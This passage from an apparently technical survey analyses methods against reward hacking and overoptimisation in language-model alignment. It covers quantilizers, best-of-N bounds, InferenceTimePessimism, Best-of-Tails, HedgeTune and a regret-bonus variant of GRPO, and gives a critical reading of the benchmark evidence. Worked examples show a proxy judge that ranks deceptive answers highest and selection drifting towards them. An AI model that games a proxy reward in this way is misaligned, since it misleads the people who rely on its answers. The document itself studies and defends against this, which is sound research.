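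Errors that average zero at every level of quality are not enough either. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the average, and for the rest it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from these noisy responses, none of which has a true reward above 1. As the selection threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected responses tends to 1, not to zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better of the noisy responses are more likely to pass a high threshold. Stronger selection still cannot raise the average above 1, although much better responses exist.

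## Rejection sampling when the model answers

Some robust policies need no training. The system draws several responses from the reference model, scores them with the proxy and uses the scores to decide which one to return. Best-of-N always returns the top-scoring response, but more cautious rules sometimes reject it because a very high score can mean that the proxy is wrong.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) is a simple rule of this kind. It ranks the reference model's responses by proxy score and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the model's probability. It then samples one of these in proportion to its probability under the model. With q = 1, this is the same as sampling from the reference model, and when q is close enough to zero, it always returns the top-scoring response.

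No response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(y) ≥ 0 is a harm that the proxy fails to count, then

E_π[c(y)] = Σ π(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(y) c(y)

*New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, states that sampling from the top 10% of responses causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the reference model, and sampling from the top 1% causes at most 100 times. This limit holds even if the developer does not know which responses are harmful.

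The two-answer example reaches the limit. The reference model gives the bad answer 3% of the time and the judge ranks it first, so with q = 0.1 the top tenth contains every bad answer and the bad share rises to 30%. That is better than the 63% from training at β = 4, but far worse than the 3% without the judge.

A quantilizer also maximises a form of worst-case value. Suppose the true reward equals the proxy score minus an unknown harm that averages at most a under the reference model. The least favourable reward puts all the harm on the response whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor, so the worst-case value is

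E_π[r̂(y)] − a · max_y π(y)/π₀(y)

For any limit 1/q on that factor, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy score, so some value of q maximises the whole expression. Ryan Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains why a small a can be reasonable. People who write a reward function may forget some failures, but they are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

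The guarantee is only as good as the reference model, and MIRI notes that the rule depends strongly on this choice. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The factor of 1/q compounds, so a system that applies q = 0.1 to each of 20 successive choices could make one particular sequence 10²⁰ times as likely as it is under the reference model. Applying the rule to a language model's complete responses is therefore much safer than applying it to individual tokens.

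### What best-of-N guarantees

Best-of-N has a guarantee too, although a weaker one. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference model, as in the previous section. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that, once N is large enough compared with C(π*), the regret is at most a constant times

R_max · C(π*) · log(R_max/ε) / N + ε√N

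The term with N in the denominator accounts for the risk that none of the draws is as good as a response from the best policy π*. The term ε√N is the coverage bound ε√C with C replaced by N, because the coverage coefficient of best-of-N is at most N. This term grows with N because a larger batch is more likely to include a rare response that the proxy badly overrates.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms behave as follows when C(π*) = 10, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1:

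| N | Too few good draws (C/N) | Proxy error (ε√N) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best N grows in proportion to (C/ε)^(2/3), and the regret bound at that N shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3). The pessimistic rule of the previous section does better, because its bound shrinks in proportion to ε itself. Making the proxy 1,000 times more accurate divides the best-of-N bound by about 100 and the pessimistic bound by 1,000.

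A sharper proof would not close this gap, because the paper constructs cases in which the regret of best-of-N grows like ε√N, and others in which it stays above roughly ε^(2/3) at every N, even though the reference model covers the best policy well. This happens because raising N finds better responses but also removes the only protection against the proxy's errors.

Best-of-N recovers the better rate under a stricter measure, the absolute coverage from the previous section, here relative to the reference model:

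C∞(π*) = max_y π*(y)/π₀(y)

If N is about C∞ · log(R_max/ε), the regret is at most about ε√(C∞ · log(R_max/ε)). But C∞ can be far larger than C. Suppose π* gives one response one time in a thousand, the reference model gives it one time in a million, and the two agree on the relative frequency of all other responses. Then C is about 2 and C∞ is 1,000.

For questions with right and wrong answers, the two coefficients are equal. The best policy can be the reference model restricted to correct answers, which raises the probability of each correct answer by the same factor. If the reference model is right 4% of the time, both coefficients are 25.

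### InferenceTimePessimism

*InferenceTimePessimism*, the algorithm that the same paper proposes, gives the two jobs to separate parameters. N sets the amount of computation and η sets the caution. The target is a policy from the section on water-filling,

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/η)

and the algorithm samples from it in four steps:

1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score them.
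2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/η) over these responses is 1.
3. Draw a fresh batch of N responses and give each the weight w = max(0, (r̂ − λ)/η).
4. Go through the batch in order, accepting each response with probability w/M, where M = (R_max − λ)/η is the largest possible weight. Return the first one accepted. If the whole batch fails, return one more draw from the reference model.

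Finding λ takes little computation, because a program only has to sort the scores and test one candidate threshold between each neighbouring pair.

Suppose four equally common responses score 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and R_max = 1. With η = 0.1, the amounts by which scores exceed λ must add up to 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so λ = 0.7 and the top two responses exceed it by 0.3 and 0.1. With η = 0.5, the amounts must add up to 2.0, which lowers λ to 0.1.

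| Score | Weight, η = 0.1 | Chance of acceptance | Share of outputs | Weight, η = 0.5 | Chance of acceptance | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | 100% | 0.75 | 1.8 | 100% | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 33% | 0.25 | 1.4 | 78% | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.8 | 44% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The final step accepts one draw in 3 on average at η = 0.1 and one in 1.8 at η = 0.5, so less caution (a smaller η) requires more draws.

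The connection with worst-case value comes from a short piece of algebra. Over all rewards within root-mean-square distance ε of the proxy, a policy's worst-case value is V̂(π) − ε√C(π), as the previous section showed. The target policy instead maximises V̂(π) − (η/2)C(π). For any positive η,

ε√C(π) ≤ (η/2)C(π) + ε²/(2η)

because the right side minus the left is half the square of √(ηC) − ε/√η. The algorithm's objective, less the fixed amount ε²/(2η), is therefore never above the worst-case value. The two are equal when η = ε/√C(π), and at the matching value of η both rules choose the same policy.

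The inequality also gives the guarantee. Following the steps of the earlier proof, the regret of the target policy is at most

ε√C(π*) + (η/2)C(π*) + ε²/(2η)

which equals 2ε√C(π*) at η = ε/√C(π*). Developers rarely know ε or C(π*), but moderate mistakes are affordable. An η ten times too large or too small makes the bound about three times as large.

The algorithm needs roughly R_max/η draws, times a logarithmic factor, to approximate its target. Increasing the number of draws, N, beyond that doesn't weaken the guarantee, a property the paper calls *scaling-monotonicity*. Performance that starts above the guaranteed bound can still fall a little as N grows, but it can't fall below the bound.

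Linear weights also make rejection sampling practical. Rejection sampling can be used for the exponential tilt too, but it may need about exp(β · R_max) draws when high scores are rare. With R_max = 1 and β = 10, that is about 22,000 draws. With the same penalty weight, η = 1/β = 0.1, the largest weight M in InferenceTimePessimism is at most 11.

### Tests on maths and science questions

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* compares the two methods on GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH (harder, competition-style problems) and the college maths and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. The true reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The reference models are Llama-3-3B, Phi-3-Mini, Phi-3-Small and Mistral-7B (3 to 7 billion parameters). The proxy rewards come from four reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

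The experimenters generated about 20,000 responses to each question and resampled batches from this pool. Best-of-N used N = 8,192. InferenceTimePessimism had the same budget and the best η that the experimenters found. These are the results for Mistral-7B, as percentage changes relative to the reference model's accuracy:

| Reward model | GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, InferenceTimePessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
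|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | +4% | −12% | +10% | −20% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +25% | +22% | +46% | +47% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +57% | +58% | +130% | +133% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | +53% | +64% | +91% | +102% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N made Mistral less accurate than no selection did, while InferenceTimePessimism made it slightly more accurate. With the 8-billion-parameter reward model, InferenceTimePessimism improved accuracy less than best-of-N did.

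The other reference models follow the same pattern. Across the 44 combinations of task, reference model and reward model, InferenceTimePessimism led in 28 and best-of-N in 15, with one tie. InferenceTimePessimism led in 20 of 22 cases with the two smaller reward models, but in only 8 of 22 with the two larger ones. Many of the differences were not statistically significant.

InferenceTimePessimism also did better when the experimenters tuned η and fixed N at 8,192. When they tuned N as well, the two methods performed similarly. The paper attributes this to the right-or-wrong scoring, under which a well-chosen N should in theory be nearly optimal. InferenceTimePessimism's theoretical advantage would have to appear on tasks where answers are scored by degree, for example on the correctness of a whole proof.

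### Best-of-N judged by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that average reward is often the wrong measure for such tasks, because developers usually train reward models on comparisons and often evaluate language models the same way. The paper instead uses the *win rate*, the chance that a response from the policy has a higher true reward than one from the reference model, with a tie counting as half.

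They measure the proxy's error in the same way, as the chance ε_pw that the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two reference responses is better. A tie under only one of the two rewards again counts as half a disagreement. Multiplying every proxy score by 10 changes neither ε_pw nor the output of best-of-N, but it would greatly change the squared error used above.

For coverage they use

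E_M(π*) = E_π₀[max(0, π*(y)/π₀(y) − M)]

This is the share of π*'s probability that a policy cannot match if it can multiply reference probabilities by at most M. Ignoring logarithms, the win-rate regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times N · ε_pw + E_N(π*). Sriraman and Block also prove that every algorithm has cases where its regret is at least about the minimum over M of M · ε_pw + E_M(π*). Best-of-N with the right N is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee.

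This does not contradict the earlier result, because the win rate does not measure how much better or worse a response is. In the deceptive-answer example, where about half of the reference model's answers are good, best-of-7 raises the average true reward from 0.49 to 0.95 and wins 74% of comparisons (the maximum possible is 75%). If a deceptive answer is worth −500 instead of −5, the average true reward of best-of-7 falls to −2.5, but it still wins 74% of comparisons.

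Sriraman and Block show that a small ε_pw does not guarantee a small regret in average reward. The win rate is a natural measure for creative writing, where nobody can put a number on how much a better metaphor improves a piece, but a poor one for medical advice, where a single dangerous instruction can outweigh many small improvements.

Setting N too high also lowers the win rate, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws N responses and returns one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks from the top 100. As N grows, the variant approaches a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Its regret is at most a constant times E_M(π*) + M · ε_pw + 1/N, so for a fixed M, extra draws can only improve the guarantee. If the win rate is measured against a model other than the reference model, the bound grows by a factor of up to L, the largest ratio between that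 model's probability for a response and the reference model's, and the 1/N term becomes √(M/N).

They also prove that the policy behind InferenceTimePessimism can have a win-rate regret many times larger than this variant's, even with the best η. The deceptive-answer example gives an idea of why rankings can be safer than scores, here measured by average true reward:

| Rule | Setting | Deceptive answers | Average true reward |
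|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceTimePessimism | η = 0.21, calculated from ε | 2.1% | 0.87 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | η = 0.5, the best value | 1.0% | 0.94 |
| Best-of-N | N = 7, the best value | 0.7% | 0.95 |
| Best-of-N | N = 1,000 | 63% | −2.79 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.5, the best value | 0.2% | 0.99 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.01 | 10% | 0.40 |

The judge scores the deceptive answer 5 and the good one 1. Linear weights favour the deceptive answer by at least 5 to 1 unless λ is negative, while a quantilizer with q = 0.5 weights the two equally because both are in the top half. But choosing q = 0.5 requires knowing that about half of the model's answers are good, and the other settings marked as best depend on similar knowledge.

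### Setting caution from the highest scores

One setting may not suit every prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the degree of caution prompt by prompt, using the pattern of the highest proxy scores. After rescaling scores to lie between 0 and 1, they assume that the chance of a score within u of the maximum is

P(1 − r̂ ≤ u) = u^(1/κ)

High scores are rare when κ is small. With κ = 0.2, one response in 100,000 scores above 0.9, compared with about 63% when κ = 5. Hsu and colleagues call the tail heavy when κ is large, but Kwa and colleagues use the term in a different sense, which doesn't apply here because no score can exceed 1.

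They then expand an upper bound on regret for very small and very large κ. When high scores are rare, exponential weights pick them out better than linear weights do, while staying at a similar distance from the reference model. Selection can add little when high scores are common, so it is better to limit that distance.

The Best-of-Tails algorithm moves between the two kinds of weight. It draws N responses and estimates κ from the K = √N highest scores with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring tails:

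κ̂ = (1/K) Σ log[(1 − r₍K+1₎)/(1 − r₍i₎)]

where r₍i₎ is the i-th highest score and the sum runs over the top K. It sets α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀), with κ₀ usually the median estimate across prompts, so a typical prompt has α = 1.5. Finally, it picks one of the N responses with probability proportional to

[1 + (α − 1) · r̂/τ]^(1/(α − 1))

where τ controls how strongly the scores matter. As α approaches 1, these weights become exponential, and at α = 2 they are linear.

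The tests used Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B and Mistral-7B on the three benchmarks above, with the same four reward models and N from 1 to 1,024. Pythia-1.4B answered open-ended prompts from AlpacaFarm, for which a larger reward model supplied the true reward. As N grew, best-of-N's accuracy often rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method's levelled off early. Best-of-Tails beat both on MATH with Mistral-7B and Gemma-RM. It matched best-of-N on MMLU with Llama-3-3B and Llama-RM, and matched the pessimistic method on GSM8K with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-RM.

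The pessimistic end of this family is milder than InferenceTimePessimism. At α = 2 the weights are proportional to r̂ + τ, so every response with a positive score has a nonzero probability. For the scores 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 with τ = 0.1, the probabilities are (0.39, 0.32, 0.21, 0.07). InferenceTimePessimism gives the same probabilities at η = 0.7, but no positive τ matches it when η is below 0.6, the average score. Hsu and colleagues describe their pessimistic baseline with similar unthresholded weights, which may partly explain why it levelled off early.

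A deeper doubt is that the tail shows how the proxy's scores are spread out, not where they are wrong. For example, a judge that gives a very high score to one deceptive answer in a thousand produces the kind of rare high scores for which the theory recommends exponential weights. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge more practical limits: the estimate of κ is noisy when N is below 50, scores that form several clusters can distort it, and the formula for α is a heuristic.

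### Finding the best setting with a few labels

Another approach is to choose N using some true-reward labels. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, as N grows, the average true reward of best-of-N either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best N.

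The proof replaces each proxy score with its percentile among the reference model's responses, so the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the true reward equals this percentile except in the top 5%, where it is zero. The average true reward of best-of-N is (N/(N + 1)) · 0.95^(N+1), which peaks at 0.62 when N = 4 and falls to 0.07 by N = 50.

The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of responses with both proxy scores and true rewards and solves for the turning point. It also works for *soft best-of-N*, which draws N responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(β × proxy score). Raising β helps as long as, among the responses the policy currently gives, those with higher proxy scores still have higher true reward on average. The turning point therefore comes when the covariance between proxy score and true reward reaches zero.

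Khalaf and colleagues also introduce *Best-of-Poisson*, which chooses the number of draws at random. It takes a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-N with that many draws. The best of n percentiles is below x with probability xⁿ, and averaging this over the random n gives x · e^(μ(x − 1)). The density of the returned percentile is therefore

(μx + 1) · e^(μ(x − 1))

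This is close to the exponential tilt. For the same average score, its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 0.007 higher than the tilt's. With μ = 9, the method uses 10 draws on average and behaves much like a tilt with β = 10. It avoids the 22,000 draws mentioned earlier because high percentiles, unlike high raw scores, are never rare.

Best-of-Poisson approximates KL-regularised training on percentile scores using little compute, so it has the same weaknesses. The protection against reward hacking comes from using true-reward labels to choose μ.

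In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt with Pythia-1.4B and made the proxy misleading only for the top-scoring ones. Even when it was misleading for just the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from N = 50 onwards. In a more realistic test, they followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues and trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. When overoptimisation appeared, tuning N, μ or β found the peak in true reward and avoided the decline after it. The best setting was β = 0, which is the reference model itself, when optimising the proxy lowered true reward from the start.

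The labelled sample may by chance contain none of the rare errors, which is also a problem when estimating a proxy's correlation. In the deceptive-answer example, the estimated curve would then keep rising with N, and HedgeTune would not stop at 7.

### Costs, and when best-of-N is enough

Training takes a lot of computation once, whereas sampling adds computation to every answer. Drawing 100 responses to a question takes roughly 100 times the computation of generating one, plus 100 calls to the proxy. But developers can change the proxy or the level of caution without retraining, and they don't need access to the model's weights.

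InferenceTimePessimism needs about R_max√C(π*)/ε draws for its best guarantee, again times a logarithm. With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, that is a few hundred draws before the logarithm, compared with about 100 for best-of-N to reach its weaker guarantee. No method that only samples and scores responses can match the better guarantee with many fewer than 1/ε draws. The extra draws can be worthwhile when the output has lasting value, such as when developers use rejection sampling to choose outputs for people to label.

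Best-of-N with a tuned N is enough when answers are either right or wrong, or when the win rate is the real goal. Tuning N also requires some true-reward labels, and the reference models and prompts must be similar enough for one N to suit them all. Without such labels, a quantilizer or InferenceTimePessimism is safer, because drawing more samples cannot make either method less cautious than the chosen level.

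These rules can only return responses that the reference model draws. Sriraman and Block prove that even with a perfect proxy, matching a policy that makes good responses M times as common takes about M draws. If the reference model gives a good response one time in a million, a million draws have only a 63% chance of including one, and changing the model itself is more efficient.

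## Fine-tuning with a bonus that reduces worst-case regret

Wang and colleagues apply minimax regret to training the model itself. Their method runs GRPO, the algorithm described in the first section, and changes only the reward for each sampled response. The reward is the response's proxy score plus a bonus, which is largest for responses that score well but that the model rarely gives.

### A smooth version of the maximum

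For one prompt and an ℓ1 budget δ, minimising worst-case regret amounts to maximising

F(π) = E_π[r̂(y)] − maxᵢ(r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)

The maximum identifies the adversary's target. Water-filling solves this problem when a program can list every response, but a trainer sees only a small group of samples. The target is usually a response that the policy rarely gives. If the policy gives it one time in 1,000, a group of 16 samples has a 1.6% chance of containing it, so using the largest value in the group would often pick the wrong response.

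Wang and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth function that depends on every response:

F_τ(π) = E_π[r̂(y)] − τ log Σᵢ exp((r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)/τ)

The temperature τ controls the smoothing. The sum is between its largest term and n times that term, where n is the number of possible responses. The smooth function therefore exceeds the true maximum by at most τ log n, which vanishes as τ approaches zero.

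For free-form text this limit is very loose. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and responses of 128 tokens, log n is about 1,500, so at τ = 2 the two functions could differ by about 3,000 points, while the proxy scores in the experiments rose by less than 3. The smooth objective keeps the general shape of worst-case regret, but the theory does not guarantee that their values are close.

### Why the gradient is a bonus

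Ordinary training makes each sampled response more or less probable in proportion to its score. In symbols, the gradient of the average score is

E_π[r̂(y) ∇ log π(y)]

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the network's weights. The score r̂ᵢ appears here because it is the rate at which the objective rises with πᵢ. For the smooth objective, that rate is

∂F_τ/∂πᵢ = r̂ᵢ + δσᵢ, with σᵢ = exp((r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((r̂ⱼ − δπⱼ)/τ)

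A trainer can therefore maximise F_τ with the usual algorithm by adding a bonus of δσᵢ to each proxy score. The σᵢ add up to 1, so the bonuses divide the budget δ among the adversary's possible targets.

The bonus is large when r̂ᵢ is high and πᵢ is low, and it shrinks as πᵢ rises, because a policy that seldom gives a response would gain little if the proxy had underrated that response.

The bonus depends only on the proxy score and the policy's probabilities, so it cannot distinguish an underrated response from an overrated one. In the two-answer example, the bad answer scores well and is rare. With δ = 2 and τ close to zero, the whole bonus goes to the bad answer until its share of responses reaches 75%, the minimax-regret share at that budget. The bonus favours the good answer only beyond that point.

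### Estimating the bonus from a group

The denominator of σᵢ still includes every possible response. Wang and colleagues estimate it by importance sampling, which divides each sample's term by the probability of drawing that sample. A rare sample gets more weight because it represents many similar responses that are not in the group.

The probability of a complete response is extremely small, so they divide it by the total for the group. For a group of G responses drawn from the current policy π, this gives

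π̃ₖ = πₖ / (π₁ + … + π_G)

They also rescale the budget to δ̃ = (G/n)δ. If vₖ = exp((r̂ₖ − δ̃π̃ₖ)/τ), the final shaped reward is

r̃ₖ = r̂ₖ + δ̃ · G · vₖ / Σₗ(vₗ/π̃ₗ)

GRPO then standardises these rewards within the group as usual. The extra computation is negligible because the model already calculates token probabilities as it generates text.

The next table shows the calculation for a group of four responses with τ = 2 and δ̃ = 10, which matches the default budget of 2.5 per response. For response B, v = exp((1.8 − 10 × 0.1)/2) = 1.49. The sum in the denominator is 24.4, so the bonus is 10 × 4 × 1.49/24.4 = 2.45.

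| Response | Proxy score | Share of the group's probability | Bonus | Shaped reward | Standardised score without bonus | Standardised score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 50% | 0.37 | 2.37 | 1.11 | −0.13 |
| B | 1.8 | 10% | 2.45 | 4.25 | 0.78 | 1.67 |
| C | 1.0 | 30% | 0.60 | 1.60 | −0.54 | −0.85 |
| D | 0.5 | 10% | 1.28 | 1.78 | −1.36 | −0.69 |

Plain GRPO would reinforce A most. With the bonus, it reinforces only B and makes A slightly less likely. D also overtakes C, despite scoring lower, because D is rarer. If these four were the only possible responses, the smooth objective would be highest with A at about 37%, B at 33%, C at 19% and D at 10%. The update moves A, B and C towards those shares, but it also lowers D, which is already at its share.

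Groups of 16 are small for this kind of estimate. Wang and colleagues prove an error bound that holds with probability 1 − η if the number of samples is at least

2 (maxᵢ σᵢ/πᵢ)² log(4/η)

The ratio σᵢ/πᵢ measures how well the policy's samples cover the adversary's targets. If σ assigns 10% to a response that the policy produces once in 1,000 samples, the ratio is at least 100, and 95% confidence requires about 88,000 samples. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the ratio is largest for the rare, high-scoring responses that the bonus is meant to promote. A response that never appears in a group gets no bonus.

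The formula also makes every bonus in a group almost disappear when one response is very improbable, because that response makes the denominator very large. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this side effect. If D's share falls from 10% to 0.01% and the other three keep their relative proportions, the largest bonus drops from 2.45 to about 0.004, and the update is nearly the same as plain GRPO's.

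Such differences arise easily between complete responses. If each token of one response is 10% less probable than the corresponding token of another, the first response is about 700,000 times less probable after 128 tokens. Averaging the log-probability over tokens would reduce the problem, but the published formula uses the probability of the whole response. The reported logs cover scores and KL divergence but not the size of the bonus, so readers can't tell how often it vanished during training.

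### A budget that grows during training

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used a version of the growing budget from the section on plausible rewards. They set δ̃ to 10 times the estimated KL divergence, averaged over the latest 20 updates. They left out the starting budget that comes from a pilot sample, so training began as plain GRPO.

At a KL divergence of 32, where the method performed best, this budget is about 320, or 20 for each of the 16 responses. The average proxy score had risen by only 2.5 at that point, so the budget is hard to interpret as an estimate of the proxy's error. With a budget this large, a response's bonus depends much more on its probability than on its score. A response with 5% of the group's probability gets a bigger bonus than one with 10%, unless the more probable one scores at least 16 points higher.

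### The benchmark

The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion parameters. Its prompts came from hh-rlhf, a public collection of conversations with an assistant. The proxy was a DeBERTa reward model with about 184 million parameters, and the evaluator was a larger DeBERTa reward model. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the proxy on 20,000 comparisons labelled by the evaluator. The proxy and the evaluator then agreed on the better response in 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs.

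Each run made 300 updates with 16 responses per prompt, each up to 128 tokens long. Every five updates, both reward models scored the policy's responses to 512 held-out prompts. No method used a KL penalty, and the main curves are averages over five random seeds.

Alongside PPO, GRPO and a method based on worst-case value, the benchmark included versions of three earlier remedies:

- Ensembles combine several reward models, an approach that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested with both best-of-N and PPO. One version averages their scores, and the other also subtracts a penalty for disagreement.
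- BSPO, from *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), assigns a low value to tokens that are improbable under the reward model's training data.
- InfoRM, which Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, introduced, trains a reward model to discard information that does not help to predict preferences.

The table gives each method's highest evaluator score, as a gain over the initial policy, along with the proxy score's gain and the KL divergence at that point.

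| Method | Peak evaluator gain | Proxy gain at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bonus, smooth, growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.47 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.82 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.23 |
| Regret bonus, hard maximum | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.09 |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.19 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.15 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.34 |
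| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.73 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.26 |

The smooth regret bonus raised the evaluator's score by 13% more than GRPO did, and raised the proxy score by less. Wang and colleagues also emphasise its smaller gap between proxy and evaluator gains, 1.10 compared with 1.53 for GRPO, but the size of that gap means little because the two reward models may use different scales.

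The hard-maximum variant gives the whole budget to the sampled response with the largest r̂ₖ − δ̃π̃ₖ. It did worse than plain GRPO, and the standardisation step may explain why. With the default budget of 40, the chosen response gets a standardised score of about 3.9 and the other 15 get about −0.3 each, almost regardless of their proxy scores, so the trainer learns very little from those 15.

Wang and colleagues tested a hard and a smooth bonus, each with a fixed and a growing budget. The growing budget did better than the fixed one, and the smooth bonus with a growing budget did best.

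Wang and colleagues also repeated the benchmark with a weaker and a stronger proxy. The weaker one was the same DeBERTa model without fine-tuning, which agreed with the evaluator on 73.6% of pairs. Overoptimisation was more severe with this proxy, and the methods' evaluator scores differed more. The stronger proxy, with about 435 million parameters, agreed on 95.2% of pairs, and most methods produced similar results with it. They conclude that the bonus is most useful when the proxy is informative but imperfect. Its advantage shrank when the proxy improved, but these tests used the same small policy and evaluator.

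### How strong the evidence is

The evaluator is another reward model, so the benchmark does not show whether people would prefer the resulting answers. Although the evaluator never supplied rewards during training, it labelled the comparisons for the proxy, and Wang and colleagues used its scores to choose the settings for their bonus. They describe only one held-out set of prompts, so they may have chosen those settings on the same 512 prompts used for the final results.

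The tuning was also uneven. Wang and colleagues tried 25 settings for the regret bonus with a growing budget. They tested five growth rates with the hard bonus, and the same five rates at each of four temperatures with the smooth bonus. The best growth rate was the largest they tried. They report a single configuration for PPO and GRPO, and no comparable search for the other methods. The best of many settings tends to score higher partly by chance, and the lead over GRPO is only 0.16. The plots show the variation between seeds, but they do not report a significance test for this lead.

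The results for BSPO and InfoRM conflict with those in the original papers. In the original BSPO tests, which used a 7-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model, BSPO achieved the highest gold score, ahead of PPO, KL penalties and ensembles. Those tests used a single network to score responses and predict which tokens the training data supported. Wang and colleagues instead scored responses with their shared proxy and trained a separate model to identify unsupported tokens.

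The difference is larger for InfoRM. Miao and colleagues used their specially trained reward model as the reward, and found that the gold score kept rising where a standard reward model led to overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues kept the ordinary proxy and subtracted a small penalty calculated from an InfoRM model, so the score of 0.87 is not a direct test of the original method.

The ensembles were also at a disadvantage because their five reward models were all smaller than the main proxy. Their low scores may be due to these weaker members rather than a flaw in combining them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* also found that, with its largest reward models, the benefit of an ensemble became clearer in longer training runs.

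The comparison does not include a tuned KL penalty. Wang and colleagues argue that such a penalty limits how far a policy can pursue a faulty score but does not correct the score. Their bonus does not correct it either, since it contains no new information about the true reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does include this baseline, testing six penalty weights for GRPO with a 1-billion-parameter model and four with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. If the penalty acts like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, it might not have raised GRPO's peak of 1.27, but it could have prevented a later decline.

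Comparing peak scores also assumes that a developer knows when to stop training. The evaluator scored about 60 checkpoints in each run, and the table reports the best point for each method. A developer with only the proxy would see its score keep rising and could train well past that point. Miao and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no gold model. It measures the extent to which the trained model's responses become outliers in InfoRM's internal representation. For developers without such a signal, it would be more useful to compare final scores after a fixed number of updates.

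Some of the gain may be unrelated to errors in the proxy. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) finds that GRPO tends to reinforce correct solutions that are already probable, and tests a simple reward for improbable ones. On the hardest version of a small artificial task, plain GRPO reduced the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeded almost to the level of guessing. Adding the reward raised it significantly. *ReCo* (2026) addresses the same bias by reducing the weight of responses that are likely to appear repeatedly in a group.

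Neither method uses an uncertainty set, but both help less common responses, as the regret bonus does. Wang and colleagues do not compare their method with a simple bonus for rarity, so we cannot tell from the benchmark how much of the gain comes from minimising regret. We also cannot tell whether the gain would persist in larger models or longer responses. Longer responses would also make the probabilities within a group more uneven, and the smooth bonus tends to vanish when they are uneven.

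## Fine-tuning for the worst plausible value

Most robust training methods maximise worst-case value instead of minimising regret. The adversary's choice of reward changes with the policy, so a direct implementation would have to solve a second optimisation problem after every update. The methods below avoid this either by using a formula for the adversary's choice or by training a reward model to act as the adversary.

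### Measuring reward against a baseline

Many of these methods subtract the reward of a fixed baseline policy π_b, such as the reference model. One formula covers this rule and the two robust rules from earlier sections:

max_π min_{r∈U} ( E_π[r] − b(r) )

Worst-case value sets b(r) to zero. Minimax regret sets it to the reward of the best policy under r. The baseline rule sets it to E_πb[r], the baseline's expected reward under r, and so maximises the guaranteed improvement on the baseline. This choice of b(r) is intermediate between the other two, but the policy it produces can be more cautious than either of theirs, as in the job-training example.

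The baseline's improvement on itself is zero under every reward, so the best guaranteed improvement is never negative. If U contains the true reward, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's reward also cancels any error that is the same for every response to a prompt.

The result depends on the baseline. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, if the baseline always gives B, no mixture improves on it under both rewards, so the rule keeps B. If the baseline gives each response a third of the time, the rule gives A one sixth of the time and B five sixths of the time, which guarantees an improvement of 1/6.

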